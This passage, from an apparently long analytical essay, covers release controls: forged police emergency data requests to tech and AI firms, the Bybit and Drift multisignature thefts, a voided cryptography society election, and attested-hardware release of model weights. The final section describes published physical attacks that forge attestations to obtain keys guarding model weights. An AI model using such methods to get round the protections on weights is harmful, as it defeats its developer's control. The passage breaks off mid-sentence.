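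Jacobs, in *Hackers are pretending to be cops*, recounts a late 2025 *Wired* finding that the broadband company Charter Communications gave a New York gamer's name, home address, phone numbers and email address to a hacker posing as a Florida police officer. Charter, which declined to comment, answered within minutes. According to TechRadar's *Hackers posing as law enforcement are tricking Big Tech to get access*, some impostors do not control a police account and instead use an email address that resembles a police address.

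Prosecutors have brought a few cases. KrebsOnSecurity (2023) reported charges against two alleged members of ViLE, a group that prosecutors linked to extortion using fake emergency requests. The Justice Department later announced prison sentences of 27 and 25 months. Both men were convicted of conspiracy to commit computer intrusion and aggravated identity theft after they breached a federal police database, so their sentences are weak evidence of how courts would punish a forged request on its own.

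Nobody has published a good estimate of how common forged requests are, but genuine ones are numerous. KrebsOnSecurity (2024) cites Verizon's figure of more than 36,000 emergency requests in the second half of 2023, or about 200 a day. Verizon provided records in response to roughly 90% of all police demands in that period.

### Why companies believed the forgeries

A company is right to grant an emergency request only if the account belongs to a police body, the person using it is an officer with authority to ask, and somebody is in danger. Discord confirmed that the account was genuine, inferred from this that the sender was an authorized officer, and took the sender's word that somebody was in danger. The check worked as designed, but a genuine account is not evidence of an emergency, and it was no longer good evidence of identity once an intruder had the password.

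The number of possible senders makes this worse. The United States alone has roughly 18,000 police agencies, and there are tens of thousands worldwide. Mark Rasch, a former federal prosecutor, told Krebs that there is no validated master list of people authorised to make these demands, and that any such list would change constantly. In threshold terms, this is a 1-of-18,000 scheme, because an attacker needs only one agency's account. Even if each agency had a 99.9% chance of keeping intruders out of its email for a year, about 18 would still have a break-in.

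Nicholas Weaver, a security specialist at Berkeley, suggested that the FBI could act as the sole identity provider for state and local police, but doubted whether it could tell in real time that a request really came from a small-town department. The FBI's own systems are also vulnerable. In November 2021, hackers exploited a flaw in one of its portals to send a false alert from a real FBI address to thousands of police agencies.

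According to the FBI, criminals exploit the need for speed in emergencies to cut short the analysis of their requests. An employee who delays a genuine request to check it may contribute to a death and will know it, but may never find out that a request they answered was forged. Allison Nixon of the security firm Unit 221B told Bloomberg that everyone who mistakenly answered a forged request was trying to do the right thing, and that quick answers had saved lives many times.

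Impostors have also got past the ordinary process, so urgency cannot be the whole explanation. The digital rights group EFF describes a forged search warrant that nobody flagged, even though it lacked a form required in the state it supposedly came from, named an officer who did not exist and arrived from a private email account. Requiring a judge's signature protects users only if someone checks that the signature is genuine.

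Schneier (2024), in *Criminals Exploiting FBI Emergency Data Requests*, calls this a non-technical version of the backdoors he has long opposed in encryption.

### Portals, phone calls and other checks

Many companies now want police to use a vetted portal instead of email. An officer registers once, and the portal's operator can watch for signs that someone else has taken over the account. The best-known independent operator is Kodex, which former FBI agent Matt Donahue co-founded in 2021. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2022), Kodex gives police requesters something like a credit rating, in which officials with a long record of valid requests score higher than newcomers.

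Kodex told KrebsOnSecurity in 2024 that it had processed 1,597 emergency requests in a year, that 485 of them had failed a second check, and that it had suspended nearly 4,000 police users. The figures show that Kodex's portal stops requests, but an honest officer can also fail a check, so the 485 may not all have been forgeries.

Impostors can also get into portals. Criminals have claimed to sell Kodex accounts, though Donahue replied that having an account does not mean someone can send anything. Google confirmed in September 2025 that somebody had created a fraudulent account in its police portal, according to TechRadar's *Google confirms hackers created their own account in sensitive law enforcement portal*. Google disabled the account and said that nobody had used it to make requests or access data. AI companies that give vetted users access to restricted models have similar trouble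 with stolen accounts.

About 60 technology companies were routing all their police requests through Kodex by late 2024, so a forgery that one company spots can alert the others. But they also all rely on Kodex for evidence, so a mistake in vetting one officer could mislead many companies at once. A portal protects a company only if the company stops accepting requests by email, which Meta and Snap had not done in 2022.

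In a call-back, the company phones the police body on a number it already has, or finds independently, and asks whether the officer sent the request. This confirmation is harder to fake with a stolen inbox. A number taken from the request itself would be useless, because it would come from the same source as the email. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, recommended both call-backs and portals in remarks quoted by Android Authority.

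Apple's guidelines in 2022 said that the company *may* contact the requester's supervisor to confirm an emergency. This is a better check than confirming that the officer exists, because a supervisor might know about the case. The FBI also advises contacting the sender and the originating authority, but only once a reviewer becomes suspicious. This advice is weak because a good forgery does not arouse suspicion, so a company that wants to catch one has to call about requests that look fine.

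Digital signatures are much harder to copy than emailed scans. In July 2021, a bipartisan group of senators introduced the Digital Authenticity for Court Orders Act, which would require courts to sign surveillance orders digitally. This would help against forged warrants but do little about emergency requests, which have no court order to sign. Police could sign the requests themselves, preferably with a key that a thief cannot get by stealing a password, but the signature would still not establish that anyone was in danger.

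Reviewing requests afterwards can at least protect later victims. Discord investigated and told police about the stolen account. A company could also regularly send each police agency a list of the requests made in its name, so that an honest chief could spot the false ones.

Public statistics are less useful for this purpose. Apple, for example, does not count forgeries separately. It received 3,343 emergency requests in the second half of 2025 and gave data in 79% of cases, compared with 93% of 1,162 requests in the second half of 2020. The lower rate is weak evidence of better screening, because Apple rejected or challenged only 258 of the later requests and supplied nothing in another 433 for reasons such as having no matching data.

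The remaining measure is for a company to disclose only the information the emergency requires, which lowers the harm if the request turns out to be false. This works well for message archives but badly for locations, because police looking for a missing person need the same information that a stalker would.

### What a call-back costs

In an invented example, a company receives 1,000 emergency requests, of which 20 are forged, and calls the police back to verify each one. The calls stop 18 of the forgeries but also delay 49 of the 980 genuine requests, because nobody at the police station picks up or the person who does has never heard of the case.

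| | Answered promptly | Stopped or delayed |
|---|---|---|
| Forged requests (20) | 2 | 18 |
| Genuine requests (980) | 931 | 49 |

False releases fall from 20 to 2. In exchange, 5% of people in real emergencies wait longer for help. Let *R* again be the cost of a false release, and let *D* be the average cost of delaying a genuine request. Ignoring the staff's time, the call-back is worth making when

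18 × R > 49 × D, or R > 2.7 × D.

So calling is justified only if a false release is nearly three times as harmful as a delay, which depends mostly on how long the delay lasts. Suppose a delay leads to a death in one of every 500 genuine emergencies it affects. Over 10,000 requests, calling would protect 180 people's data from impostors but lead to about one death. Reasonable people could disagree about that tradeoff. If shorter delays cut the risk to one in 5,000, the expected number of deaths would fall to about 0.1, and the case for calling would be much stronger. Staffing police phone lines overnight may therefore do more good than improving tests for forgeries.

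The share of forgeries matters just as much. If only 2 of the 1,000 requests were forged and the check performed equally well, it would delay about 28 genuine requests for every forgery it stopped, instead of 2.7. If 200 were forged, it would stop more than four forgeries for every genuine request it delayed. No count of forgeries has been published, so companies are choosing how much to check without knowing, as far as the public record shows, which of these situations they are in.

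Nearly three-quarters of the 67 requests that do not pass are genuine, so an unanswered call is poor grounds for a final refusal. The company should try another number or another officer, and it can preserve the data in the meantime. Federal law already requires preservation on request for 90 days, renewable once. But preserving the data does nothing for a person who needs help within the hour.

### Requests to AI companies

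AI companies receive emergency requests too, in far smaller numbers than Apple or Verizon.

| Company and period | Emergency requests | Requests that led to disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 1 | 1 |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 10 | 1 |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 28 | Not given |
| Anthropic, January–June 2025 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 0 | 0 |

The latest government-request report listed on Anthropic's transparency hub (Anthropic, 2026), as updated in July, covers the end of 2025. Emergency requests to OpenAI nearly tripled between the last two reporting periods, but so did requests for account details under ordinary legal process, which rose from 224 to 620. The rise in emergency requests probably reflects more police interest in ChatGPT generally rather than a specific shift toward emergency requests, genuine or forged.

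OpenAI disclosed data in one of the ten emergency cases in late 2025, a far lower rate than Apple's. Ten cases are too few to establish much, and OpenAI does not give its reasons. It may have been careful, or the requests may have been poor. It may also have wrongly refused some genuine requests.

Since January 2026, OpenAI has required every government request to come through Kodex. Under the same policy, an emergency request must describe the emergency and explain why there is no time for legal process and how the data would avert the harm. These answers give a reviewer information about the emergency and not just the sender, but they come from the requester, so they help most if the reviewer uses them to ask a second person about the case.

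Anthropic likewise waives its requirement for legal process when disclosure may avert imminent physical harm or death. It takes requests by email and, according to its *Law Enforcement Requests*, asks for an official agency address and a contact's phone number. An impostor who has broken into a police inbox can supply both, so a call to verify the request would have to use a number obtained independently.

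## Approval by several keyholders: the Bybit and Drift thefts

An attacker who forges a police request usually has to convince only one employee. The obvious remedy is to require several people to approve each release. Cryptocurrency companies have relied on this for years to protect very large sums.

Cryptocurrency exists as entries on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. Normally, whoever holds the private key for an entry can move the money. A multi-signature wallet, or multisig, gives that control to a program on the blockchain, which carries out an instruction once *k* of its *n* authorised signers have signed it. This is a threshold scheme like Shamir's, except that each signer keeps a separate key and nobody rebuilds a shared secret. The same kind of program can also control non-financial powers, such as the power to change an exchange's rules in an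 emergency.

The trigger condition is that *k* people who understand an instruction want it carried out. The evidence is *k* valid signatures on a string of data. The program checks the signatures reliably but cannot test whether the signers knew what the data meant.

Cryptocurrency wallets that require approval from several keyholders provide the best public record of how threshold schemes perform against determined attackers. A single theft can exceed a billion dollars, and the attackers include North Korean state groups that spend months preparing. The ledger records the time of every transaction, and victims hire forensic firms whose findings often become public. This record can show how threshold schemes fail, but it can't be used to estimate how often they fail, because thwarted attempts usually don't make the news.

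According to Trail of Bits' *The $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025), in three large thefts in eight months, people signed something different from what they saw on their screens. The victims were the exchange WazirX ($230 million), the lending platform Radiant Capital ($50 million) and the exchange Bybit (about $1.5 billion).

### Bybit: three signatures and one false screen

Bybit kept a large store of the cryptocurrency ether in a cold wallet, whose keys stay off the internet. On 21 February 2025, its staff began what they took to be a routine internal transfer from that wallet. At least three authorised signers had to approve it, and they did so through Safe{Wallet}, a website belonging to an outside company, Safe.

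Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025) conclude in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* that the website showed the signers the transfer they intended. The signers actually signed an instruction that gave control of the wallet to a program written by the thieves, who then emptied it. The thieves took $1.46 billion, according to *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* in Communications of the ACM.

The Bybit theft was the largest cryptocurrency theft on record until 29 October 2026, when thieves took about $6.3 billion from the exchange Binance. Donnelly (2026) reports in *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened* that Binance's own systems signed the thieves' transactions and that nobody stole its keys. Exchanges let such systems pay out without human approval so that customers can withdraw quickly. The Bybit theft is more informative about threshold schemes because several people looked at and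 approved the transaction.

The thieves got in through a single laptop, according to findings by Safe and the forensic firm Mandiant quoted in The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025). On 4 February, a Safe developer downloaded a malicious software project, probably after being tricked into it. The thieves took over the laptop and used stolen login tokens to get around Safe's multi-factor authentication. They then altered the website's code so that it worked normally except when Bybit's signers were approving a transaction from the cold wallet.

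Bybit (2025) announced that the two forensic firms it had hired, Sygnia and Verichains, had found no sign of a break-in on Bybit's systems. Bybit stood to benefit from that conclusion, but DL News saw Sygnia's report and quoted the same conclusion from it, and Safe confirmed the findings.

The Bybit thieves needed only the laptop of one person, who did not work for Bybit and had no authority to sign anything. On the day of the theft, Trail of Bits had supposed that they had broken into several signers' devices separately, which is the kind of effort a threshold scheme is meant to require.

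The signers had another chance to notice the alteration, because a person normally sees the data again before signing, either in their own wallet software or on a hardware wallet, a small device that holds the key. Rivas and colleagues compared how the genuine and altered transactions would have looked on these displays. They differed mostly in strings of digits that few people could interpret. The most telling difference was the type of operation, but Bybit had made a legitimate transaction of the same type in January. Some hardware wallets cannot display the details at all, so their users have to sign without seeing them.

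Rivas and colleagues say that Bybit's signers approved the data without checking it carefully, but also that designers should expect people to do this. The second point seems more important, because a rule that depends on three busy people decoding digits by eye every time will eventually fail.

### The arithmetic of a shared evidence source

Suppose a wallet has five signers, and an attacker has a 10% chance of deceiving each one, independently of the others. Under a 3-of-5 rule, the attack succeeds if the attacker deceives at least three.

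- Exactly three: 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² = 0.0081
- Exactly four: 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 = 0.00045
- All five: 0.1⁵ = 0.00001

The total is 0.00856, or about 0.9%. The 10 and the 5 count the ways to choose which signers the attacker deceives. Under a 2-of-5 rule, deceiving exactly two is also enough, which adds 10 × 0.1² × 0.9³ = 0.0729 and brings the total to about 8.1%. Requiring three signatures instead of two makes the attack about 9.5 times less likely to succeed.

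If all five signers instead trust the same screen, and the attacker has a 10% chance of falsifying it, the attack succeeds 10% of the time under either rule.

Most real organisations fall between these extremes. Their signers exercise some independent judgement but also share some software. Let *s* be the chance that the attacker falsifies the shared source, and let *P* be the chance that the attacker deceives enough signers one by one. The overall chance of a false release is then

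s + (1 − s) × P.

The third column of the table sets *s* at only 1%. The last column assumes that each signer has a 10% chance of being unreachable when a genuine request arrives.

| Approvals needed | False release, signers judge separately | The same, plus a 1% chance of a false shared screen | False release, all trust one screen | False refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 9.1% | 10% | 0.05% |
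| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 1.8% | 10% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 1.0% | 10% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 1.0% | 10% | 41% |

Even a 1% chance of a false screen doubles the risk of a false release under the 3-of-5 rule, and no threshold can bring that risk below *s*. Moving from three signatures to five lowers the chance of a false release by less than one percentage point but raises the chance of a false refusal from under 1% to 41%. An organisation in this position should next invest in a second, independent way of seeing what it is signing, and keep the number of signers the same.

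These probabilities are invented, and nobody knows the real ones for Bybit. But an attacker who can choose will look for the shared source, because one success there replaces several elsewhere. The last false-release column is therefore more realistic than it may look.

### Drift: an emergency power with no delay

Drift is an exchange that runs as a set of programs on the Solana blockchain. A five-member Security Council could replace the exchange's administrator, change its price data sources and adjust its withdrawal limits. Blockaid's *$285M Gone* describes the council as an emergency body that could act fast without a full vote, so it held an override power. According to BlockSec's *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026), any two members could act with immediate effect by the time of the attack.

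On 1 April 2026, attackers used approvals from two members to make themselves Drift's administrator. They then had the exchange accept a worthless token as security for loans, relaxed its withdrawal limits and took out real assets in 31 withdrawals over about 12 minutes. Drift first put the loss at about $280 million (Garcia, 2026, *Latest crypto hack sees thieves make off with 280 million from Solana*). BlockSec calculated $285 million, and Drift's later list of stolen assets totals $295.7 million.

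The withdrawal limits were meant to contain this kind of loss. But the council had authority over the limits, so anyone who took control of the council could remove them.

Drift said in a statement on 5 April that the preparations took about six months. The later dates in this timeline come from BlockSec's reading of the public ledger.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | People posing as a trading firm approach Drift contributors at a conference |
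| December 2025 to January 2026 | The group deposits more than $1 million of its own money on the exchange |
| 23 March 2026 | Four accounts for storing non-expiring approvals appear on the ledger, two of them linked to council members |
| 27 March | Drift re-forms the council because a member is changing, which voids the approvals already collected |
| 30 March | Another such account appears, linked to a member of the new council |
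| 1 April | The attackers use two stored approvals and drain the exchange |

Published accounts disagree about how the attackers got the approvals. BlockSec thinks the attackers misled two members into signing and that the members' keys remained safe. Crowell & Moring's *Drift Protocol Exploit* (2026) also describes members who signed without realising what they were approving. Nexus Mutual's *Drift Protocol* gives more weight to the malware that the attackers had placed on at least two contributors' devices, and classifies the theft as a key compromise. In June, Drift (2026) reported that Mandiant had conclusively attributed the attack to a North Korean group, UNC6862, but did not explain how the group had obtained the approvals.

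If two members at Drift misunderstood what they were approving, the attackers falsified the trigger, as at Bybit. If malware produced the signatures without the members' involvement, the attackers bypassed the members' judgement, and a clearer description on the screen would not have helped.

Three features of the council's rules made the theft easier, and they did so in different ways.

Drift's low threshold reduced the number of people the attackers had to reach. A 3-of-5 rule would have required them to reach another signer, but it might not have stopped the theft, so Nexus Mutual is too confident in arguing that this rule alone would have changed the outcome. Three signatures did not prevent the Bybit theft. The group behind the Drift theft had also spent months getting to know several contributors, and when Drift voided the group's approvals, the group replaced them within three days.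 If the council members trusted the group because their colleagues did, they were also relying on a shared source of evidence, a fictitious company with a convincing history.

**Approvals that did not expire** let the attackers collect signatures and choose when to use them. An ordinary signed transaction on Solana expires after about 90 seconds if nobody submits it. The attackers instead used a durable nonce, which keeps a signed transaction valid indefinitely and has legitimate uses such as signing on an offline machine. This is almost the opposite of a nonce's role in remote attestation, which is to make old answers useless. BlockSec notes that a signer cannot withdraw such an approval unless whoever controls the nonce account updates that account.

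Making approvals expire can help more than expected. Suppose an attacker tries to deceive each of five signers once a week for ten weeks, with a 10% chance of success each time, and failed attempts raise no alarm. If approvals expire at the end of each week, the attacker has to deceive enough signers in the same week, whereas approvals that never expire can be accumulated over time. The chance of collecting enough approvals at some point in the ten weeks is as follows.

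| Approvals needed | Approvals lapse each week | Approvals never lapse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 57% | 95% |
| 3 of 5 | 8% | 77% |

If approvals never expire, requiring a third signature lowers the risk only from 95% to 77%. Making approvals expire as well lowers it to 8%. The two safeguards work best together because a higher threshold is much less useful against an attacker who can collect signatures one at a time.

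The expiry period also has to be short. Nexus Mutual writes that the attackers had their approvals signed months in advance, but BlockSec's timeline suggests otherwise. If re-forming the council voided the earlier approvals, the ones the attackers used were at most five days old and would still have been valid under a one-week expiry rule.

Without a waiting period, Drift lost its last chance to stop the takeover. Nexus Mutual reports that Drift had eliminated the period in the same reorganisation on 27 March, five days before the theft. The thieves needed 12 minutes to empty the exchange, whereas a 24-hour delay would have put the change of administrator on the public ledger a day before it took effect.

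A delay helps only if someone is assigned to read the queue of pending proposals; otherwise it mainly adds inconvenience. The accounts that held the non-expiring approvals were visible on the ledger from 23 March, and Drift apparently did not react to them in the nine days before the attack. A delay would probably have worked better than this suggests, because a proposal to replace the administrator is far more conspicuous than a new account.

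### The election nobody could count

The Bybit and Drift thefts were false releases. The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), the main scholarly society for cryptographers, had a false refusal in November 2025, with no attacker involved.

The association had held its annual election with Helios, an online voting system that keeps ballots encrypted. Three trustees each held part of the decryption key, and the system needed all three parts to decrypt the result. In a notice to members, reproduced in *When your security is too secure* (Gutmann, 2025), the association explained that this rule prevented any two trustees from colluding to fix the outcome or read individual votes. One trustee had irretrievably lost their part of the key, which the association called "an honest but unfortunate human mistake". Nobody could decrypt the tally, so the association had to void the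 election.

Expertise evidently does little to prevent someone from losing a key. Schneier's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* names the trustee who lost it as Moti Yung, the cryptographer who, with Yair Frankel, had found some of the attacks on Clipper.

The association reran the election from 21 November to 20 December with a new trustee in Yung's place. DIGIT reports that the association also lowered the threshold to two of three and gave trustees written procedures for looking after their keys.

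If each trustee has, say, a 2% chance of losing a key before the count, a 3-of-3 rule fails 1 − 0.98³ = 5.9% of the time. A 2-of-3 rule fails only about 0.1% of the time, when at least two trustees lose their keys, but it lets any two trustees read the ballots if they conspire. heise online's *WTF* observes that the association had evidently considered collusion a much greater risk than locking itself out. That was probably a misjudgement, since the trustees were three well-known researchers counting votes for posts in a scholarly society.

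An unreachable signer usually comes back, which ends the false refusal, but if every keyholder must approve, a lost key makes the refusal permanent. The cryptographers were delayed by a month but could vote again. If the key had protected the only copy of an encrypted file, the file would have been unrecoverable.

### What the victims changed, and whether it would have worked

Drift's plan for reopening addresses nearly every weakness that outside investigators identified. Signers must use dedicated devices and verify each transaction outside the main signing program before approving it. Critical administrative actions will take effect only after a delay, with alerts while they are pending. Drift will disable durable nonces for all signers and keep the signers' identities confidential. Bybit's *The Billion-Dollar Heist and What It Means for Crypto Security* (2025) groups the company's own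 changes under security audits, stronger wallets and better information security.

The evidence for these measures comes from reconstructing the thefts and asking what would have interrupted them. This is weaker than a controlled test, partly because a capable attacker would have adapted, as the Drift attackers did when the council changed. Some of the advice also comes from companies with a commercial interest in it. Blockaid's analysis, for example, promotes the company's own automated co-signer.

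The case for an independent display is strongest at Bybit, where the deception depended entirely on the false website. Rivas and colleagues judge that a hardware wallet with a readable screen can protect a signer even if an attacker fully controls the signer's laptop. But their reconstruction also shows that the thieves hid the important part of the transaction in an instruction nested inside another. The standard that makes such messages readable does not decode nested instructions, so a signer with an independent display could still have approved the transaction without understanding it.

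Rivas and colleagues therefore also suggest a simpler wallet. Bybit mostly needed to send currency from one address to another, but its wallet's program could carry out almost any instruction, including one that replaced the program itself. A wallet that permitted only transfers could have shown each signer the amount and destination in plain terms, and would have had no instruction for handing over control. This is more dependable than training people to read digits, because it works even when nobody reads carefully.

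**Separate channels** serve the same purpose as calling a police station back on a number from another source. One signer might check a transaction with different software on a different network, or an internal service might compare it with a list of permitted operations. Rivas and colleagues think such a service might have prevented the theft. Safe has since added a check that rejects a proposed transaction if its signature belongs to different data. This closes the gap the thieves used, but Safe runs both the check and the website, so Bybit would still be relying on one supplier. A second channel can also become a new shared source if every signer uses the same verification tool.

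The Drift timeline is close to a natural experiment on expiring approvals. Re-forming the council cancelled the approvals the attackers had gathered, as an expiry rule would have done, but this delayed them by a few days at most. If approvals had lapsed after the usual 90 seconds, the attackers could not have stored two of them and waited for a convenient moment. They might still have obtained both at once, especially if they controlled the members' devices. Expiry is easy to adopt and makes an attack harder to coordinate, but it doesn't stop an attacker who can get new signatures on demand.

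**Delays** are the only one of these measures that can work after every signer has been fooled. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of falsifying the signers' shared screen, and a reviewer using other evidence catches 80% of false actions during the delay. The risk of a false release falls to 2%, which no increase in the threshold could achieve. If the reviewer relies on the same screen as the signers, the risk stays at 10%.

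A delay would matter even more for model weights than for cryptocurrency, because some issuers can freeze stolen tokens. Donnelly reports that about 44% of what the thieves took from Binance was frozen within a day or so.

Drift's council existed to act quickly. A 48-hour wait would have made it nearly useless for stopping a theft already under way, and each failure to respond to a real emergency is a false refusal. But not all of the council's powers needed the same speed. Pausing withdrawals is urgent and easy to undo, so two members could reasonably do it at once, even on weak evidence. Replacing the administrator or lifting the withdrawal limits is rarely urgent and can be ruinous, so those changes could require four members and a two-day wait. Before the theft, Drift's rules let two members do either, and imposed no delay on replacing the administrator or lifting the limits.

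## Model weights released to attested hardware

People approved the transactions that emptied Bybit's wallet and Drift's exchange. In NVIDIA's design for running an encrypted model in a customer's data centre, programs decide whether to release the key, based on a statement signed by the hardware. An attacker can't influence that decision by rushing someone or befriending them at a conference. But the customer has the machine and can open its case, and researchers showed in autumn 2025 how much this physical access matters.

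### Why weights leave the developer's servers

A developer that refuses to ship its weights loses customers who can't or won't send their data to outside servers. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, describes growing pressure on AI labs to hand valuable models to customers who insist on using infrastructure they control. Some want a "sovereign" cloud that stays within their own country's legal borders. Other companies train open models further on their own data and so have valuable weights of their own. A contract can forbid copying, but the model's builder has no technical means of enforcing it once the weights leave its data centre.

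Confidential computing, the technology that is supposed to fill this gap, was first developed to stop a cloud provider's staff from reading the data of companies that rented its servers. Releasing model weights to a customer reverses the roles, because the secret belongs to the model's supplier and the customer has the machine.

### A processor closed to its owner

Encryption can protect data on disks and on its way across networks, but a machine has to hold data in readable form to compute with it, and whoever runs the machine can then read it from memory. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor designed to prevent even the machine's owner from doing this. As ANSSI's *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) explains, the memory chips hold only encrypted data, which the processor decrypts internally and encrypts again before sending it back to memory.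 The hardware keeps the encryption key where no software, including the operating system, can read it.

Intel's older SGX protects part of a single program. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs as software on a real one. Large models also need graphics processors (GPUs), so NVIDIA has built similar protection into its chips. Red Hat (2026) lists the Hopper and Blackwell generations as supporting it, with Rubin to follow. A component inside each GPU verifies the chip's firmware, its built-in software, before the operating system can communicate with the GPU.

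A remote verifier cannot inspect the machine directly, so it relies on attestation. The processor produces a report containing a hash of the running software, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code. The report also gives the processor model, the firmware version and an identifier unique to that chip. The processor signs the report with a key that the manufacturer has certified. A verifier that trusts the manufacturer can trust the report, provided the signing key has never left the chip.

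ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, considers confidential computing a useful extra layer of defence, but not secure enough against targeted attacks by a hostile administrator. It also noted that none of the main platforms had been evaluated under Common Criteria, the international scheme for certifying security products. Outsiders also have trouble judging NVIDIA's implementation. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) works out parts of the architecture by examining NVIDIA's software, because the official material covered them only sparsely.

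### What each step of NVIDIA's design blocks

NVIDIA's key-release flow is a series of checks, and each one blocks a different falsification.

1. The developer encrypts the weights and writes the release policy in advance. Anyone who copies the files from the customer's disks gets only ciphertext, and a requester cannot propose easier terms later.
2. The hardware measures the software image that the customer's operator starts, so the operator can't quietly substitute one that copies out the weights.
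3. The verifier sends a fresh nonce, which blocks the replay of an old answer.
4. The machine returns measurements of the processor, the GPU and the virtual machine's software, all bound to the nonce. An ordinary machine has no certified signing key, so it can't pose as a protected one.
5. The verifier compares the measurements with its reference values. It rejects unexpected firmware, disabled security features, an unapproved GPU state and revoked certificates. This catches a genuine machine in a bad state.
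6. The key broker confirms the requester's identity and the verifier's verdict. A stranger with a perfectly good machine gets nothing.
7. The broker sends the key through a secure channel into the protected virtual machine, which decrypts the weights in protected memory. An operator watching the network sees no readable key.

NVIDIA's *Required Capabilities* adds that the system must "fail closed", meaning it must withhold the key whenever the evidence, reference values, policy or certificates do not match. This is the right default because nobody can recall the weights once they are released, although it causes more false refusals, for instance after a routine firmware update.

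The design has two weaknesses even without an attack. First, NVIDIA's flow puts the key-management service on-premises, so the customer presumably has physical control of that machine as well. Second, a match with the reference values shows only that the expected software is running, so a developer that approves a fingerprint is often trusting someone else's account of the software behind it. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an overview from the first half of 2026, Google publishes the firmware of its confidential virtual machines but not the source code. A customer can confirm which firmware is running, but can't find out what it does without reverse-engineering it. Microsoft has published the source of its equivalent, but offers no way to verify that the running program was built from that source.

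### The attacks of autumn 2025

In September and October 2025, two academic groups published three attacks on trusted execution environments. All three required physical access to the server and used cheap equipment.

The WireTap team, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, used second-hand electronics costing less than $1,000 to extract the attestation key from a server using SGX, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. Anyone with that key can sign false statements that Intel's own checking software accepts. The team demonstrated the consequences on four blockchain networks that relied on SGX. On the test network of one of them, Secret Network, they used a forged attestation to obtain a seed that the network gives only to machines it trusts. This is probably the closest published parallel to stealing a model's key from a key broker, because the network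 released a secret in response to a signed but false statement that a machine was protected.

Researchers at KU Leuven, working with the University of Birmingham, developed Battering RAM, an attack that used less than €50 of hardware to extract protected data from servers with Intel and AMD processors. Members of the team had published a related attack, BadRAM, in 2024, and the chipmakers had responded with software fixes. The researchers say the new weakness is in the hardware, so it can't be easily fixed.

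Both attacks worked only on machines with DDR4, an older type of memory. In late October, however, Chuang, Seto and colleagues extracted attestation keys from Intel machines with the newer DDR5 memory in *TEE.fail*. Intel rated these machines "UpToDate", its highest trust level, so missing security updates did not explain the attack. With a stolen key, the team could sign a false attestation for any computer. The 2026 overview mentions one forgery with nonsense measurements that still passed at the highest trust level.

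The result also extends to NVIDIA's system. Chuang and colleagues presented a genuine GPU attestation from a different computer as their own, which let them pass NVIDIA's attestation check while running GPU workloads with no protection. Eran Tromer raised much the same objection to Ray Ozzie's phone scheme, in which nothing tied the code on a seized phone's screen to that phone.

| Attack | Products | Equipment | Main result |
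|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Intel SGX, DDR4 memory | Under $1,000 | Forged attestations accepted as genuine |
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, DDR4 memory | Under €50 | Protected data extracted |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | Forged Intel attestations; NVIDIA's check passed without protection; signing keys taken from a protected AMD machine |

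The researchers tested NVIDIA's attestation through dstack, a toolkit from Phala Network. They did not test the key-release design that NVIDIA offers to model developers, but that design combines the same two kinds of evidence, from the processor and the GPU, so the result probably carries over unless a developer adds checks of its own. Refusing release when the evidence doesn't match would not help, because forged evidence can match perfectly, and the audit log would then record an ordinary, successful release.

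Someone who has the machine can easily meet the preconditions for TEE.fail. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, notes that the attack also requires control of the operating system's kernel, which would be hard for an outsider to get but which a server's operator already has. Reported attack times range from three minutes to about fifteen. An earlier estimate put the equipment cost for this kind of attack at around $170,000, and people who ran systems on trusted hardware had often assumed that only well-funded laboratories could carry it out.

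Repairing attestation alone would not be enough. Chuang and colleagues also extracted a secret directly from a protected program without using a stolen attestation key, which bypasses the check rather than falsifying the trigger. Such bypasses don't always require a physical attack. A timeline by Unmitigated Risk lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted model weights from this kind of hardware through side channels, the indirect traces that a computation leaves behind.

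### Whose hands the machine is in

The chipmakers did not dispute the findings. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the company's fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and its Xeon 6 as affected, but Intel still considers physical attacks of this type out of scope. AMD took the same position and planned no firmware updates. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that it cannot correct the memory encryption in existing processors with an update, so those processors will remain vulnerable.

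This position is more reasonable than it sounds. Chipmakers designed these products for large data centres, where the operator keeps strangers away from the servers. A Google data centre has armed guards, biometric locks and six layers of physical access control. KU Leuven warned that maintenance staff could carry out Battering RAM without leaving a trace, which may be true of the server's own records. But as the 2026 overview argues, someone would still have to bring in equipment, fit it to a live system and get the data out, and several people would probably know. A cloud company that let this happen would lose customers worth far more than most of the data it could steal.

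None of this reassures an AI company that has shipped its model to a customer's building, because the guards there work for the customer. The trigger condition is mainly meant to restrain the customer, who is also best placed to tamper with the machine. By excluding physical attacks, the chipmakers exclude the case that matters most to the developer. The Clipper chip had a similar problem, because it was supposed to restrain the same user who had physical possession of it.

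The risk of theft depends partly on who runs the hardware. A regulated bank has a contract to honor, a reputation to protect and little obvious use for stolen weights. A government running a sovereign cloud may have more use for them, and the developer would find it hard to sue. Either could also employ someone who wants to sell a model that cost billions to build and would not be deterred by a $1,000 expense.

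The number of customers matters as well. The 2026 overview points out that adding operators has opposite effects on two kinds of guarantee. If several operators run the same computation, a single honest one can expose a wrong answer, so more operators make the result more reliable. If several operators hold the same secret, any one of them can leak it. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 customers run the same model on their own premises and that each site has a 1% chance per year of leaking the weights. The chance of at least one leak in a year is then

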